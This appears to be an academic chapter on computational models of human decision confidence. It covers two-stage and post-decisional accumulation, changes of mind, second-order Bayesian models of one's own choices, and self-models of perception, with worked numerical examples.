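Totals that were all equal at the bound drift apart in the second stage, so confidence can differ between answers without any help from elapsed time. Take the motion strengths from the previous section, with a drift of 2 or 0.5 units per second, and put the bounds at 1 and −1. The table gives the average evidence for the chosen answer:

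| Motion | Answer | At the decision | Half a second later | One second later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Correct | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Strong | Wrong | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weak | Correct | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Weak | Wrong | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

After an error, the drift runs against the chosen answer, so the total evidence for that answer tends to fall. With these settings, 98% of answers are correct for strong motion and 73% for weak motion, so average confidence is also higher for strong motion.

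People are usually less confident after slow decisions, and 2DSD can explain this too if the drift varies from trial to trial. As *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* points out, a strong drift brings the accumulated evidence to the bound quickly and then carries it far past the bound after the decision, so fast answers tend to get high confidence ratings. The drift may vary because of the stimulus or because the observer's state fluctuates.

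Experiments on time pressure provide a stronger argument for 2DSD. When people are told to answer quickly, they make more errors, but their confidence ratings distinguish errors from correct answers better. A well-known rival theory predicts the reverse. In that theory, each answer has its own counter, the first counter to reach a threshold determines the choice, and confidence is the difference between the two counts. If people lower the threshold when hurried, these differences all shrink and become more alike. In 2DSD, the ratings improve with time spent in the second stage, and Pleskac and Busemeyer found that people who had hurried their choice took longer over the rating.

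Moran and colleagues found the same improvement even when the ratings did not take longer. In their simulations, 2DSD could still produce it, because lowering the bounds changes the mix of strong and weak drifts among correct answers and errors. They also caution that time pressure may alter how fast people gather evidence or how they turn it into ratings, so this test may not rule out a single-stage theory.

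The basic version of 2DSD takes τ from the data instead of explaining it. It also wrongly predicts that confidence rises with the time people take over the rating, when people actually give high ratings faster than low ones. Pleskac and Busemeyer's second version places a marker for each rating along the evidence scale. The observer may stop and report a rating when the total passes a middle marker, such as 70%, and always stops at either end marker, 50% or 100%. Moran and colleagues propose a boundary that closes in over time, so evidence that climbs quickly reaches it earlier and at a higher level than evidence that climbs slowly.

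*Evidence or Confidence* objects that most attempts to get confidence out of this sort of model add new components, which spoils the simplicity that made it attractive. The objection would be stronger if the second stage served only to fit ratings. But the second stage also implies that evidence arriving too late to influence a choice can still change someone's mind about it, and experimenters can test that directly.

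### Changes of mind

Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, asked three people to report the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle to a left or right target. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. After training, each person completed 1,500 trials, and on a small share of them the hand started towards one target, then curved round to the other. Most of these changes corrected an error, and they improved all three people's accuracy.

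Nothing new appeared on the screen after the hand started to move, but the brain was still processing the last dots shown before the movement. Motion signals take time to reach the parts of the brain that make the decision, and the decision takes time to reach the muscles. Resulaj and colleagues estimated the combined delay at 300 to 400 milliseconds, so dots shown within that period before the movement came too late to affect the first choice.

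Random fluctuations in the dots support this account. Even when motion is rightward on average, more dots than usual may briefly jump left. Fluctuations early in the trial predicted the hand's initial direction, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds barely predicted it. When people changed their minds, the late fluctuations tended to favour the final answer. This is hard to explain if people were only reconsidering old evidence, or if they had known the right answer all along and sent their hand the wrong way.

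In the model that fitted best, people switched only if the late evidence took the total past zero to a further bound on the other side, and they kept their first answer if this had not happened by a deadline. An ideal observer would switch whenever the final total favoured the other side. That rule predicts more changes than people made, all at the end of the evidence stream, but some hands turned earlier. The researchers suggest that the effort of redirecting an arm makes people reluctant to switch.

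van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, extended the method to confidence. They used four targets, so that one movement reported both the direction of the dots and whether confidence was high or low. Again the dots vanished when the hand moved. Four people each completed between 5,000 and about 9,000 trials, and they changed direction, confidence or both on 2.0% to 8.8% of them. All four changed their confidence more often than their answer, as one would expect if a little contrary evidence is enough to cause doubt and it takes more to cause a reversal.

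About 400 milliseconds of motion came too late to affect the initial report. This late motion tended to support the first answer when people went from low to high confidence, and to count against it when they went from high to low. The researchers fitted an evidence-accumulation model to the initial reports, then let it keep accumulating evidence for another 0.24 to 0.40 seconds. With three more parameters for people's reluctance to change, the model reproduced the main features of the revisions.

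van den Berg and colleagues then compared how well the first and final confidence reports separated correct initial choices from errors. The final reports did better in 18 of 19 combinations of person and motion strength, and the difference was statistically reliable in 13. Most experiments record a choice and ask for confidence afterwards. Anyone who did that here would have found that people's ratings contained information their choices lacked, and might have credited them with a separate system for monitoring their own decisions. The simpler explanation is that the same process had run for a few hundred milliseconds longer. The same caution applies to any experiment in which the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ comes out above 1.

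Late evidence does not account for every change of mind. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) observed changes of mind in a motion task that supplied no further evidence after the first decision. Most of these changes followed unusually slow initial responses, which suggests a different mechanism. Resulaj and colleagues also accept that their account cannot cover cases where someone mixes up which target stands for which answer. Some error-related brain signals appear at about the moment of the response, which Fleming and Daw think may be too early for a process that gathers more evidence only after the decision.

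### Looking on after the choice

Signals still being processed when an observer decides could influence confidence without the observer doing anything to obtain them. Moran and colleagues tested whether people also keep gathering evidence after responding. In their first experiment, six people saw two arrays of black and white squares, decided which had more black squares, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. When they chose, the arrays either stayed on the screen or disappeared, at random.

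The two kinds of trial were identical up to the response and differed only in whether the arrays stayed visible afterward. This difference should not matter if confidence depends only on evidence received before the choice, even if some of that evidence is still being processed when the choice is made. Across three experiments of this kind, however, whether the stimulus remained available after the choice affected how well confidence separated correct answers from errors. This is stronger evidence than a good model fit, because the experimenters manipulated the late evidence directly. But the task encouraged people to keep looking, because the rating had no time limit and participants received a score after each trial that depended on both their accuracy and their stated confidence. People who have to give a quick rating with nothing at stake may not keep looking.

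Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart (2021), in *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, found that people's confidence can keep changing with evidence that does not affect their choice. They showed 20 people sequences of tilted, striped patches, about three a second, and asked which of two overlapping categories the tilts came from, one centred on 45 degrees to the left and the other on 45 degrees to the right. At first people could answer whenever they felt ready. Later they saw the same sequences but had to wait for a signal before answering, and then rated their confidence. Some of the repeated sequences stopped two patches before the person's earliest previous answer, some stopped where the person had typically answered, and some continued for four patches after their latest answer.

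People were less accurate when the patches stopped early, but four extra patches did not significantly improve their answers. The extra patches were as informative as the others, so people had apparently already decided and were waiting for the signal to respond. Consistent with this, brain activity over the motor cortex showed preparation for a response well before the signal. Yet the extra patches helped to predict people's confidence. In the model that best described their behaviour, people stopped accumulating evidence for the choice at a hidden bound but kept accumulating it for confidence.

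Balsdon and colleagues also identified two signals in electrical activity recorded from the scalp. One followed the evidence behind the choice and weakened after people had privately committed to an answer. The other, which the researchers traced to the superior parietal and orbitofrontal cortices, followed the evidence behind the confidence rating and continued to the end of the sequence. In the results on changes of mind, one running total could support both the choice and the confidence rating, but if one total stops while another continues, there must be at least two. The two are not independent, because in the best model both used the same noisy impressions of the patches, with further noise added to the confidence total.

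People can also lose evidence as time passes. In *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations*, Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2024) showed people a computer-generated face and asked either which way it was looking or which of its eyes was darker. The brain works out gaze direction at a late stage of visual processing and contrast at a very early one. The researchers matched the tasks for difficulty and, after every two answers, asked people which was more likely to be correct. They then compared these judgements with those of an ideal observer who had exactly the evidence behind the choices.

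Twenty people did the first experiment in a laboratory, and groups of between 81 and 93 did the others online. When the signal to respond came 800 milliseconds after the picture instead of 100, confidence was less accurate about which eye was darker but more accurate about gaze. A burst of visual noise after the picture made confidence about the darker eye even less accurate but did not affect confidence about gaze. In a fifth experiment, which used a walking figure made of dots, delay again had opposite effects on confidence about the figure's heading and confidence about the rotation of a few of the dots.

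The measure accounted for how well people did the tasks, so a change in their choices is unlikely to explain the result. Balsdon and colleagues conclude that people base confidence largely on the representation of the stimulus they still have after deciding, and that simple visual features fade faster than complex ones. They model this within 2DSD by letting more noise enter some representations than others. Extra time can therefore improve or worsen confidence judgments, depending on whether the evidence is still building up or has begun to decay.

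### Clarity and elapsed time

Later evidence about the answer does not explain why people's confidence also depends on how clear a stimulus looks. The most developed of the current sequential models has a separate term for clarity. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, introduced the model as dynaViTE, short for dynamical visibility, time and evidence. In slightly simplified notation, its confidence variable is

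c = [wE + (1 − w)V] / T^λ

E is the accumulated evidence for the chosen answer, including evidence that arrives during the interval τ after the decision. V is a second running total, of evidence about how visible or reliable the stimulus is. T is the total accumulation time, w sets the balance between E and V, and λ sets how much long deliberation lowers confidence. The observer converts c into a rating by comparing it with cut-offs, so c need not be a probability.

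Suppose w is 0.7 and λ is 0.5. With E at 1.2 and V at 2, c is 1.44 after one second. If E and V had taken four seconds to reach the same values, c would be half that, 0.72. Now suppose the answer was wrong and later evidence has pulled E down to −0.5. After one second, c is 0.25 if V is 2, but 0.85 if V is 4. A clearer stimulus can raise confidence in an answer even when the late evidence contradicts it. This would explain why Xue, Fung and Rahnev found that higher contrast made people more confident in their errors.

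Simpler models are special cases of the formula. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2026) show in *dynConfiR* that setting w to 1 and λ to 0 removes visibility and the time penalty, leaving 2DSD. Setting w to 1, λ to 0.5 and τ to 0 leaves a model in which confidence depends only on how long the decision took. Researchers can therefore test whether each added component improves the fit enough to justify including it, which partly answers the complaint about ad hoc components. Their software still assumes that accumulated evidence never leaks away, and it uses the observed time people spend on a separate confidence rating as an input instead of predicting it.

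### Whether this is still a readout

Van den Berg and colleagues regard the later stage as a continuation of the process that made the choice. Fleming and Daw call it "a sort of bridge" between first-order and second-order models. The formula for converting the signal into a probability has not changed, which favours calling it an extended readout. A small difference is that the observer now has to remember which answer to judge. In a plain readout, the sign of X_conf shows which answer was given, but once later evidence is added, a sum of −0.7 could follow either key press.

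A more important question is whether the answer is also evidence about the dots. It is not if X_conf keeps everything that X_act had to tell about the direction of motion. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, and the condition is

P(d | X_conf, X_act) = P(d | X_conf)

The answer depends only on X_act, so when this condition holds, knowing the answer as well cannot change the probability of either direction.

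The plain sum meets the condition. Samples of 0.5 and −1.2 add up to −0.7, and so do samples of −0.3 and −0.4. The observer answered "right" in the first case and "left" in the second, but the probability of rightward motion is 0.20 in both. Confidence is 0.20 in the first case and 0.80 in the second only because the observer is judging a different answer. This works only if the two samples are equally reliable. If the second were noisier, the observer would have to give it less weight before adding it.

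Forgetting breaks the condition, and so does noise added on the way to the rating. Suppose X_conf comes out at exactly 0, which by itself favours neither direction, after the observer has answered "right". The table shows how confident the observer should be in that answer, with σ = 1:

| What happens to the first sample | X_conf | Confidence in "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Fully kept | X_act + X_new | 0.50 |
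| Half of it leaks away | 0.5 X_act + X_new | 0.67 |
| Kept, but the sum picks up noise with a variance of 1 | X_act + X_new + noise | 0.66 |
| Completely forgotten | X_new | 0.84 |

In the last row, the observer has no memory of the first sample and the second is uninformative, but the observer still knows which answer was given and that such answers are correct 84% of the time. In the middle rows, the answer recovers part of the information lost to leakage or noise, because it still shows which side of zero the first sample fell on. When the sum is kept perfectly, the answer adds nothing, because a total of 0 means that the first sample was equally likely to have been positive or negative, whichever way the dots were moving.

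An observer who ignored the answer would report 0.50 in every row, wasting information in three of them. To use the answer, the observer needs some idea of how reliable their own choices are and how closely the signal behind those choices relates to the one available now. A readout requires no such beliefs about oneself. The post-decisional model is therefore an extended readout that is exactly right only for someone whose evidence neither fades nor picks up noise between the choice and the rating. In 2021 Balsdon and colleagues found extra noise in people's confidence, and in 2024 they found fading evidence, so most people probably don't meet this condition.

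## Confidence as an inference about one's own decision process

By the time someone rates their confidence in an answer, the evidence behind it may have partly faded, but the answer preserves some of the lost information. To use that information, the person has to infer what signal probably produced the answer, and from that signal, which way the dots were moving. In second-order models, confidence is the result of this inference. Fleming and Daw set out the mathematics, starting with a case that involves two people.

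### Rating someone else's choice

An actor and a rater watch the same moving dots. The actor receives a sample, X_act, and presses "right" if it is above 0 and "left" otherwise. The rater sees which key the actor pressed but not X_act, and receives a different sample, X_conf. The rater uses the key press and X_conf to estimate how likely the actor is to be correct.

Some noise affects both people. If more dots than usual happen to jump left on a rightward trial, both samples will tend to be lower. Noise in one person's eyes and brain affects only that person's sample. Fleming and Daw therefore draw the two samples from a bivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions:

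(X_act, X_conf) ~ N((d, d), Σ)

The matrix Σ contains the variances of the two samples, σ_act² and σ_conf², and their covariance, ρσ_actσ_conf. The correlation ρ measures how much noise the two samples share when the direction of the dots is fixed. At 0 their noise is unrelated, and at 1 it rises and falls together.

Suppose the rater's sample mildly favours left and the actor pressed "right". How much the rater should doubt the actor depends on all three numbers. The rater should doubt the actor less if the actor had a much clearer view (a small σ_act), and more if the rater had the clearer view. The correlation matters because two people who share the same noise can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

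Fleming and Daw propose that people evaluate their own choices in the same way. The process that made the choice takes the place of the actor, the process that computes confidence takes the place of the rater, and each has its own sample. The samples might differ because separate pathways in the brain carry them, because the rating uses the same neural activity at a later moment, or because one brain area receives the decision signal from another and adds noise. The model is compatible with all three possibilities and represents each by different values of σ_act, σ_conf and ρ. The correlation between the samples is probably higher within one person than between two people.

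### Averaging over the unseen signal

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each direction, given the confidence variable and the answer, is

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(X_conf | d) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for both directions and divides each result by the sum of the two. Confidence is the resulting probability of the direction that matches the answer. A readout uses only the first factor. The second factor is the probability that the observer would have given this answer if the dots had moved in direction d and the confidence variable had taken this value.

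That probability depends on X_act, which is no longer available. The observer therefore considers every value X_act might have had, weights each by how likely it is given X_conf and d, and adds up the weights of those that would have led to the answer actually given. Statisticians call this marginalising. Since every value above 0 leads to "right", the total for "right" is the area above 0 under a bell curve with

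mean = d + ρ(σ_act/σ_conf)(X_conf − d)

standard deviation = σ_act√(1 − ρ²)

If the direction was d, the confidence variable must contain noise equal to X_conf − d. The rest of the second term estimates how much of that noise also reached the decision variable.

In the worked example, σ_act and σ_conf are both 1 and ρ is 0.6, so the standard deviation of X_act given X_conf is 0.8. Suppose the observer has answered "right" and X_conf is 0, which favours neither direction. If the dots moved right, X_act had a mean of 1 + 0.6 × (0 − 1), or 0.4, and a 69% chance of being above 0. If they moved left, its mean was −0.4 and the chance was 31%. The first factor is the same for both directions, so confidence in "right" is 0.69, whereas a direct reading of X_conf would give 0.50.

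Now let X_conf be −0.7, again after the answer "right". Taken alone, this value gives rightward motion a probability of 0.20 and leftward motion 0.80. But an observer would have answered "right" on 49% of rightward trials with this X_conf, and on only 15% of leftward ones. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding response rate gives 0.097 for right and 0.122 for left, so confidence in "right" is 0.097/0.219, or 0.44. The observer still thinks the answer was probably wrong, but much less firmly than if it read confidence directly from X_conf.

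With these settings, confidence in "right" drops below 0.5 only when X_conf is below about −0.54. Over 1,000 trials, an observer who ignored the answer and read confidence directly from X_conf would doubt about 172 answers. Half of those would be correct, because when two equally noisy signals point in opposite directions, each is equally likely to be correct. An observer who used the full formula would doubt only 73 answers, 47 of them errors.

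### Why the answer counts as evidence

Pressing a key can affect a person's opinion of the dots, even though it has no effect on the dots themselves. Similarly, suppose someone finds a contract on which they once wrote "checked, no problems" but doesn't remember reading it. The note is evidence about the contract because they had read the whole thing when they wrote it. How much weight it deserves depends on how careful a reader they think they are.

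Likewise, the answer is more useful when the observer has lost more of the information in X_act. With ρ at 0.6, doubling σ_conf from 1 to 2 raises confidence in "right" at X_conf = 0 from 0.69 to 0.81, because the observer has to rely more on the answer. With σ_conf at 1, raising ρ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers that confidence from 0.69 to 0.59, because X_conf now contains most of the signal behind the answer.

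The correlation also determines how many errors the observer can detect. If the two samples have unrelated noise, confidence falls below 0.5 on about 90 of the 159 errors in 1,000 trials. This number drops to 47 at a correlation of 0.6, 20 at 0.9, and zero at 1. The confidence variable is equally precise in all four cases, but the observer detects fewer errors as the correlation rises because the confidence variable shares more of the noise that caused them. Fleming and Daw raise the possibility that the two signals are too closely coupled in some patients who lack insight into their own condition.

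The same reasoning may explain why people who choose between two items often value the chosen one more afterwards and the rejected one less. Psychologists have traditionally attributed this change to a wish to reduce the discomfort of conflicting attitudes. Fleming and Daw suggest instead that people don't know exactly how much they like things, so having picked an item gives them a reason to believe they like it.

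### How the simpler models fit inside it

Rearranging the formula for the mean of X_act shows when the answer stops being informative:

mean = (1 − k)d + kX_conf, where k = ρσ_act/σ_conf

When k is 1, d drops out, so given X_conf, the observer was equally likely to answer "right" whichever way the dots were moving. The second factor then cancels, and confidence depends on X_conf just as it does in a readout. This happens if ρ is 1 and the two standard deviations are equal, because the two samples are then the same number.

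It also happens in the post-decisional model without forgetting. Halving the sum X_act + X_new gives it the same mean as a single sample and does not change the information it contains. The result has a standard deviation of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.71 with X_act, so k is again 1. Fleming and Daw describe the three models as nested: the readout is a special case of the post-decisional model, which is itself a special case of the second-order one. The table shows what the formula gives after the answer "right", with σ_act at 1 and every X_conf scaled to have mean d:

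| What X_conf is | σ_conf | ρ | Confidence at X_conf = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision variable itself | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The decision variable averaged with an equally good later sample | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| A copy of the decision variable with added noise of variance 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| A separate sample that shares some noise | 1 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| A separate sample with unrelated noise | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |

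The noisy copy looks like a hierarchical system, in which confidence is a degraded version of the evidence behind the choice, while the separate samples look like a parallel system with two streams of evidence. Fleming and Daw treat the long-running dispute between these architectures as partly a question about parameter values. If the decision variable were extremely noisy and the confidence variable were not, an observer could answer at chance and still know which answers were right. Researchers have reported such cases and call them "blind insight".

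Answering "right" is usually evidence for rightward motion, but only if k is below 1. If σ_conf is 0.5 and ρ is still 0.6, k is 1.2, and confidence in "right" at X_conf = 0 is 0.40. An X_conf of 0 is now two standard deviations from the average for either direction, so an unusually large disturbance must have affected it. The same disturbance probably pushed the decision variable past zero to the wrong side, so for an observer with such a precise confidence signal, answering "right" is evidence for leftward motion.

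The second-order model is harder to test because it includes the readout model as a special case. If the readout model describes someone's ratings well, that does not refute the second-order model, since this person's k may just be close to 1. The choices determine σ_act, but the experimenter has to estimate σ_conf and ρ from the same ratings that these parameters are supposed to explain. Evidence for the second-order model therefore has to come from data that its special cases cannot fit, or from predictions made before anyone has seen the ratings.

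### Beliefs about one's own reliability

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows the true values of σ_act, σ_conf and ρ. Fleming and Daw doubt that people do, and separate the parameters that generate the samples from the observer's beliefs about them. The table takes the worked example, in which the true values are 1, 1 and 0.6, and changes one belief at a time. The observer has again answered "right":

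| What the observer believes | Confidence at X_conf = 0 | Confidence at X_conf = −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The true values | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| The choice is more reliable than it is (σ_act = 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The choice is less reliable than it is (σ_act = 1.5) | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| The confidence signal is noisier than it is (σ_conf = 2) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| The two signals have unrelated noise (ρ = 0) | 0.84 | 0.57 |

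An observer who overestimates the accuracy of their own choices barely reacts to contrary evidence. One who overestimates the noise in the confidence signal makes nearly the same mistake, because they give that signal too little weight. An observer who believes that ρ is 0 treats the answer and the confidence variable as independent evidence when the two share much of their noise. This observer therefore double counts evidence and becomes overconfident on average.

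These beliefs do not affect choices, because they come into play only after the answer. Two people could therefore perform identically but differ greatly in confidence. Fleming and Daw demonstrated this with simulations that varied the beliefs while holding the true values at 1.5 for σ_act, 1 for σ_conf and 0.6 for ρ. Modest errors in any one belief produced patterns of over- and underconfidence like those found in experiments. The simulations do not establish that mistaken beliefs cause people's miscalibration, because an observer who simply uses the rating scale too generously could produce some of the same curves.

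Fleming and Daw leave open how people acquire such beliefs. In a hierarchical Bayesian version of the model, the observer is also uncertain about the parameters, assigns a probability to each possible value, and updates these probabilities with experience. Suppose an observer thinks σ_act is equally likely to be 1, which would mean 84% correct answers, or 2, which would mean 69%. After learning that 34 of their first 40 answers were correct, they should raise the probability of the first value to 94%. On each new trial, they calculate confidence under both values and weight the results by the values' probabilities.

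Learning is harder without feedback. The observer can notice how often X_conf agrees with the answer (83% of trials in the worked example). But the agreement rate would be almost the same, 82%, if the two signals had independent noise and each was right 90% of the time. An observer who relied on agreement alone could not tell whether their judgements were highly accurate or the two signals agreed because they shared noise.

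Some evidence suggests that experience shapes these beliefs. Fleming describes an experiment by Marcke and colleagues in which people received false feedback about how their scores compared with those of others. Their confidence changed, but their accuracy and response times did not. The best explanation was a model in which the feedback changed people's prior belief about how accumulated evidence relates to being correct. This result is consistent with a learned belief about one's own reliability, but a simple readout could also explain it if the conversion into confidence depends on an assumed noise level.

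### Propositional confidence and the self-model

Fleming treats the second-order calculation as one kind of what he calls propositional confidence, which is confidence in one's own decisions or actions, including hypothetical ones. He writes propositional confidence as p(a = d | z, a). This is the earlier definition of confidence with X_conf replaced by z, an internal representation from perception or memory.

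The "action" can be a key press, but it can also be an unspoken proposition, such as "Shakespeare was born in the 1560s", or a prediction, such as "I will remember this word" or "I will score from here", so a person can have propositional confidence before doing anything. This also makes some animal experiments hard to interpret. In the sure-bet task, a monkey might estimate how likely it is to be right, or it might respond only to uncertainty about the motion. Fleming argues that we can't determine which from either the behaviour or the neural recordings.

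In his account, beliefs about one's own reliability come from a self-model, a mostly implicit theory of what affects one's performance. Illusions of confidence are one reason to think people have such a model. Brightening a picture of a face, or printing a word in larger type, makes people more confident that they will recall it but does not improve their recall. People may have learned that things that are easy to process are easy to remember, and apply this rule where it fails. Such a rule is a belief about the mind rather than about the face or the word, as the second-order model requires.

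The story of the actor and the rater suggests that people might use the same resources to judge themselves and others. In studies by Nicholson and colleagues that Fleming reviews, people whose confidence ratings tracked their accuracy better were also better at working out what others were thinking. Doing a simultaneous task that involved thinking about other minds interfered with the ratings, while an equally demanding task that did not involve other minds had no effect. However, recent brain-imaging studies suggest that confidence in oneself and confidence in another person depend on largely distinct networks, with perhaps one region in common. This weakens the idea of a single all-purpose rater, but it doesn't count against the mathematics, because two brain systems can carry out the same form of calculation.

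The clearest evidence that people have working knowledge of their own perception comes from a different kind of judgement, deciding that something is absent. Mazor (2025) examines these judgements in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*. Suppose a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell, smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none. This conclusion depends on the shopper's belief that they would have smelled one. If they then sniff a mandarin and find that their nose is working, they have better grounds for the conclusion, even though they have learned nothing more about the shop's stock.

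The arithmetic is a simpler version of the second-order formula. Suppose a faint letter is present on half the trials, and an observer who never imagines letters fails to see one. If they believe they would notice a letter 90% of the time, the probability that no letter was there is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. If they believe they would notice it only half the time, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The observer sees no letter in either case, so the two probabilities differ only because of what they believe about their own perception.

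Mazor defines the mental self-model as a simplified representation of one's own perception, attention and thinking that lets a person predict what they would experience in different situations. Unlike a list of facts about oneself, the model can generate predictions about situations the person has never encountered.

People may also be unable to report what the model contains. Most people can conclude almost at once that a display of red and green dots contains no orange one, which makes sense only if they expect an orange dot to stand out. Yet they cannot access this knowledge about colour through introspection.

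Self-models can also be wrong. People immediately notice a mirror-image N among normal Ns, but when there isn't one, they still check the letters one by one before reporting that it is absent. This suggests they don't expect a mirror-image N to be so easy to notice.

Mazor used an experiment to answer the objection that people could learn when to stop searching by trial and error, without a model of themselves. No target appeared on the first four trials. Some people searched for a red dot among blue dots, which is easy, and others for a red dot among blue dots and red squares, which is hard. On the first trial, people with the easy search quickly reported that there was no target, however many items were on the screen. People with the hard search took longer, and longer still when there were more items. Neither group had had a chance to adjust to the task, although both had a lifetime of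 experience looking for things.

A memory experiment by Strack and colleagues comes closer to showing cause and effect. They led some people to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and led others to believe the opposite. In a later test, people were more inclined to call a word new if they thought that kind of word was memorable, as though reasoning "I would have remembered that". In one version, people weren't told which words were memorable but learned the belief from an earlier memory task, as a hierarchical model describes.

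People seem to differ in how much they use such beliefs. In *Beliefs About Perception Shape Perceptual Inference*, Mazor, Moran and Press report three online experiments with about 250 people each. Participants said whether a letter was hidden in flickering visual noise. The researchers covered part of the noise with black pixels or bars. Covering more of the display makes a hidden letter harder to see. When there is no letter, it hardly changes the evidence for one, but it should weaken the participant's belief that they would have seen a letter if it were there.

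The extra covering did affect decisions that no letter was there, in consistently opposite ways in different people. Mazor and colleagues could explain this with a model in which people differ in how much they consider expected visibility, separately from how well they see. Random flicker that happened to resemble the letter made people faster to report it when it was there, but had a weaker effect, or none, when it was absent. This supports the assumption that people infer absence instead of perceiving it directly.

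These experiments show that people have the sort of self-knowledge that second-order confidence requires, and that many of them use it. But most of the judgements were about whether something was present, and only some involved rating an answer already given. Knowing that one would have noticed a letter is also different from knowing ρ, the correlation between the signal behind a choice and the signal behind a rating, and nobody has shown that people represent anything like it.

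### Two samples without an inference about the decider

A model can have two correlated samples without being second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense. Jang, Wallsten and Huber developed such a model for memory research in *A Stochastic Detection and Retrieval Model for the Study of Metacognition*. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of words, look at the first word of each pair, rate how sure they are that they will recall the second, and later try to recall it.

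The model assumes that a person samples memory twice, once for the recall attempt (X) and once for the rating (Y). X and Y come from a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. The person recalls the word if X exceeds a threshold, and gives a rating of 0%, 20% and so on up to 100% according to where Y falls among five cut-offs. The threshold and cut-offs may vary from trial to trial. The order of rating and recall makes no difference to the mathematics.

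The usual score in this field is the correlation between ratings and recall, which can be low because recall is noisy, because the ratings are noisy, or because the two draw on different information. Jang and colleagues built the model to measure these causes separately. For instance, ratings are well known to predict recall better if people make them some time after studying a pair. In a new experiment, the best explanation was that the delay reduced noise in the ratings. Ratings also became more accurate after people had experience of being tested, and the best explanation for this was a higher correlation between the two samples.

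In this model, the person never considers what the recall process was doing. The rating depends on Y and the cut-offs, not on whether recall succeeded. Because the rating is a position on an arbitrary scale rather than a probability, the model cannot represent mistaken beliefs about one's own reliability.

Fleming and Daw point out that the models disagree about the effect of raising ρ. It improves metacognitive sensitivity in the memory model, because the confidence rating depends more on the same information as recall, but reduces it in the second-order model, because the observer becomes less able to detect errors. Fleming and Daw suggest that experiments could decide between the two models.

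The disagreement seems to come more from the tasks than from the inference. In the memory model, an answer succeeds if X is high enough, so Y can predict success only by resembling X. In the motion task, an answer succeeds if X_act matches the direction of the dots, and X_conf carries its own information about that direction. Even an observer who ignored the second factor and rated each answer by how strongly X_conf supported it would be better at telling correct answers from errors when ρ was lower. In the worked example, the area under this observer's type 2 ROC curve falls from 0.92 at ρ = 0 to 0.80 at ρ = 1. To test whether people reason about their own decisions, an experimenter would have to compare the two kinds of rating rule within one task.

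### What only the second-order model predicts

Both the second-order model and the post-decisional model allow error detection, so it does not single out the second-order model. Error detection may not even require a second sample. *Part 2*, the modelling chapter of a registered study, describes a model in which the cut-off for the choice varies from trial to trial because of time pressure or noise in the motor system. Suppose the sample is 0.5 but the cut-off is at 0.8, so the observer presses "left". Reading the same sample again gives "left" a probability of only 0.27, and the observer has detected a mistake. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the varying cut-off makes the decision variable a noisier version of the confidence variable, so k is 1 and the answer adds no information. A folded X and a ratio of meta-d′ to d′ above 1 do not single out the second-order model either, because simpler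 models can produce both.

What remains is the use of the answer as evidence and of beliefs about the process behind it. The distinctive predictions are these:

- If the confidence variable favours neither option, confidence should still depart from 0.5, by an amount that reflects how reliable the observer believes their choices to be.
- Giving an answer should make later confidence ratings better at separating correct answers from errors, even if no further evidence arrives.
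- The answer should influence confidence more when the confidence variable is noisy, and less when it is closely correlated with the decision variable.
- Interfering with the observer's information about their own action should change confidence without changing accuracy.
- Changing what people believe about the reliability of their choices should alter confidence most on trials where X_conf is weak or contradicts the answer.

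The second prediction is the easiest to test. Some people choose and then rate their confidence, while others rate how likely they are to be right before they choose. In the worked example, average confidence before the choice is 0.86 on trials where the answer will be correct and 0.75 on trials where it will be wrong. After the choice, the averages are 0.88 and 0.63, so the gap more than doubles although the observer has seen nothing new. Readout and lossless post-decisional models predict no difference between ratings made before and after the choice if the evidence is the same at both times. The prediction also implies that researchers should be careful when comparing ratings made after a choice with behaviour such as opting out, which replaces the choice.

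Fleming and Daw also predict that confidence will be lower overall after a choice, but this prediction is less secure. In the worked example, average confidence across all trials is 0.84 both before and after the choice, because an observer with accurate beliefs is right as often as they expect to be, and a choice based on either sample would be correct 84% of the time. Average confidence drops if the confidence variable is more reliable than the decision variable, or if the experiment includes weak stimuli that the observer can't recognise as weak. An experiment that found better sensitivity without lower confidence would therefore still be compatible with the model.

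## Error detection and the influence of one's own actions

People often know that they have made a mistake before anyone tells them. Starting in the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt studied this with tasks in which people press one of several keys as fast as they can when a signal appears. The signals were easy to tell apart, so errors came mostly from haste. When Rabbitt asked people to correct their errors, they corrected most of them without any outside sign of a mistake. According to *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review of this research, the corrections were also faster than correct responses to the signals, including responses on trials that repeated the previous signal and key, which are the fastest of all. People therefore can't have been starting again from the beginning, and must have used information they were already processing when they made the error.

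A plain readout with an unbiased criterion cannot explain how people detect their own errors, because its confidence never falls below 0.5. If these errors are slips, in which the person decides on the right key but hits the wrong one, reading the same decision again would reveal the mistake. But this explanation abandons the plain readout, because the signal behind confidence is no longer the signal that determined the response.

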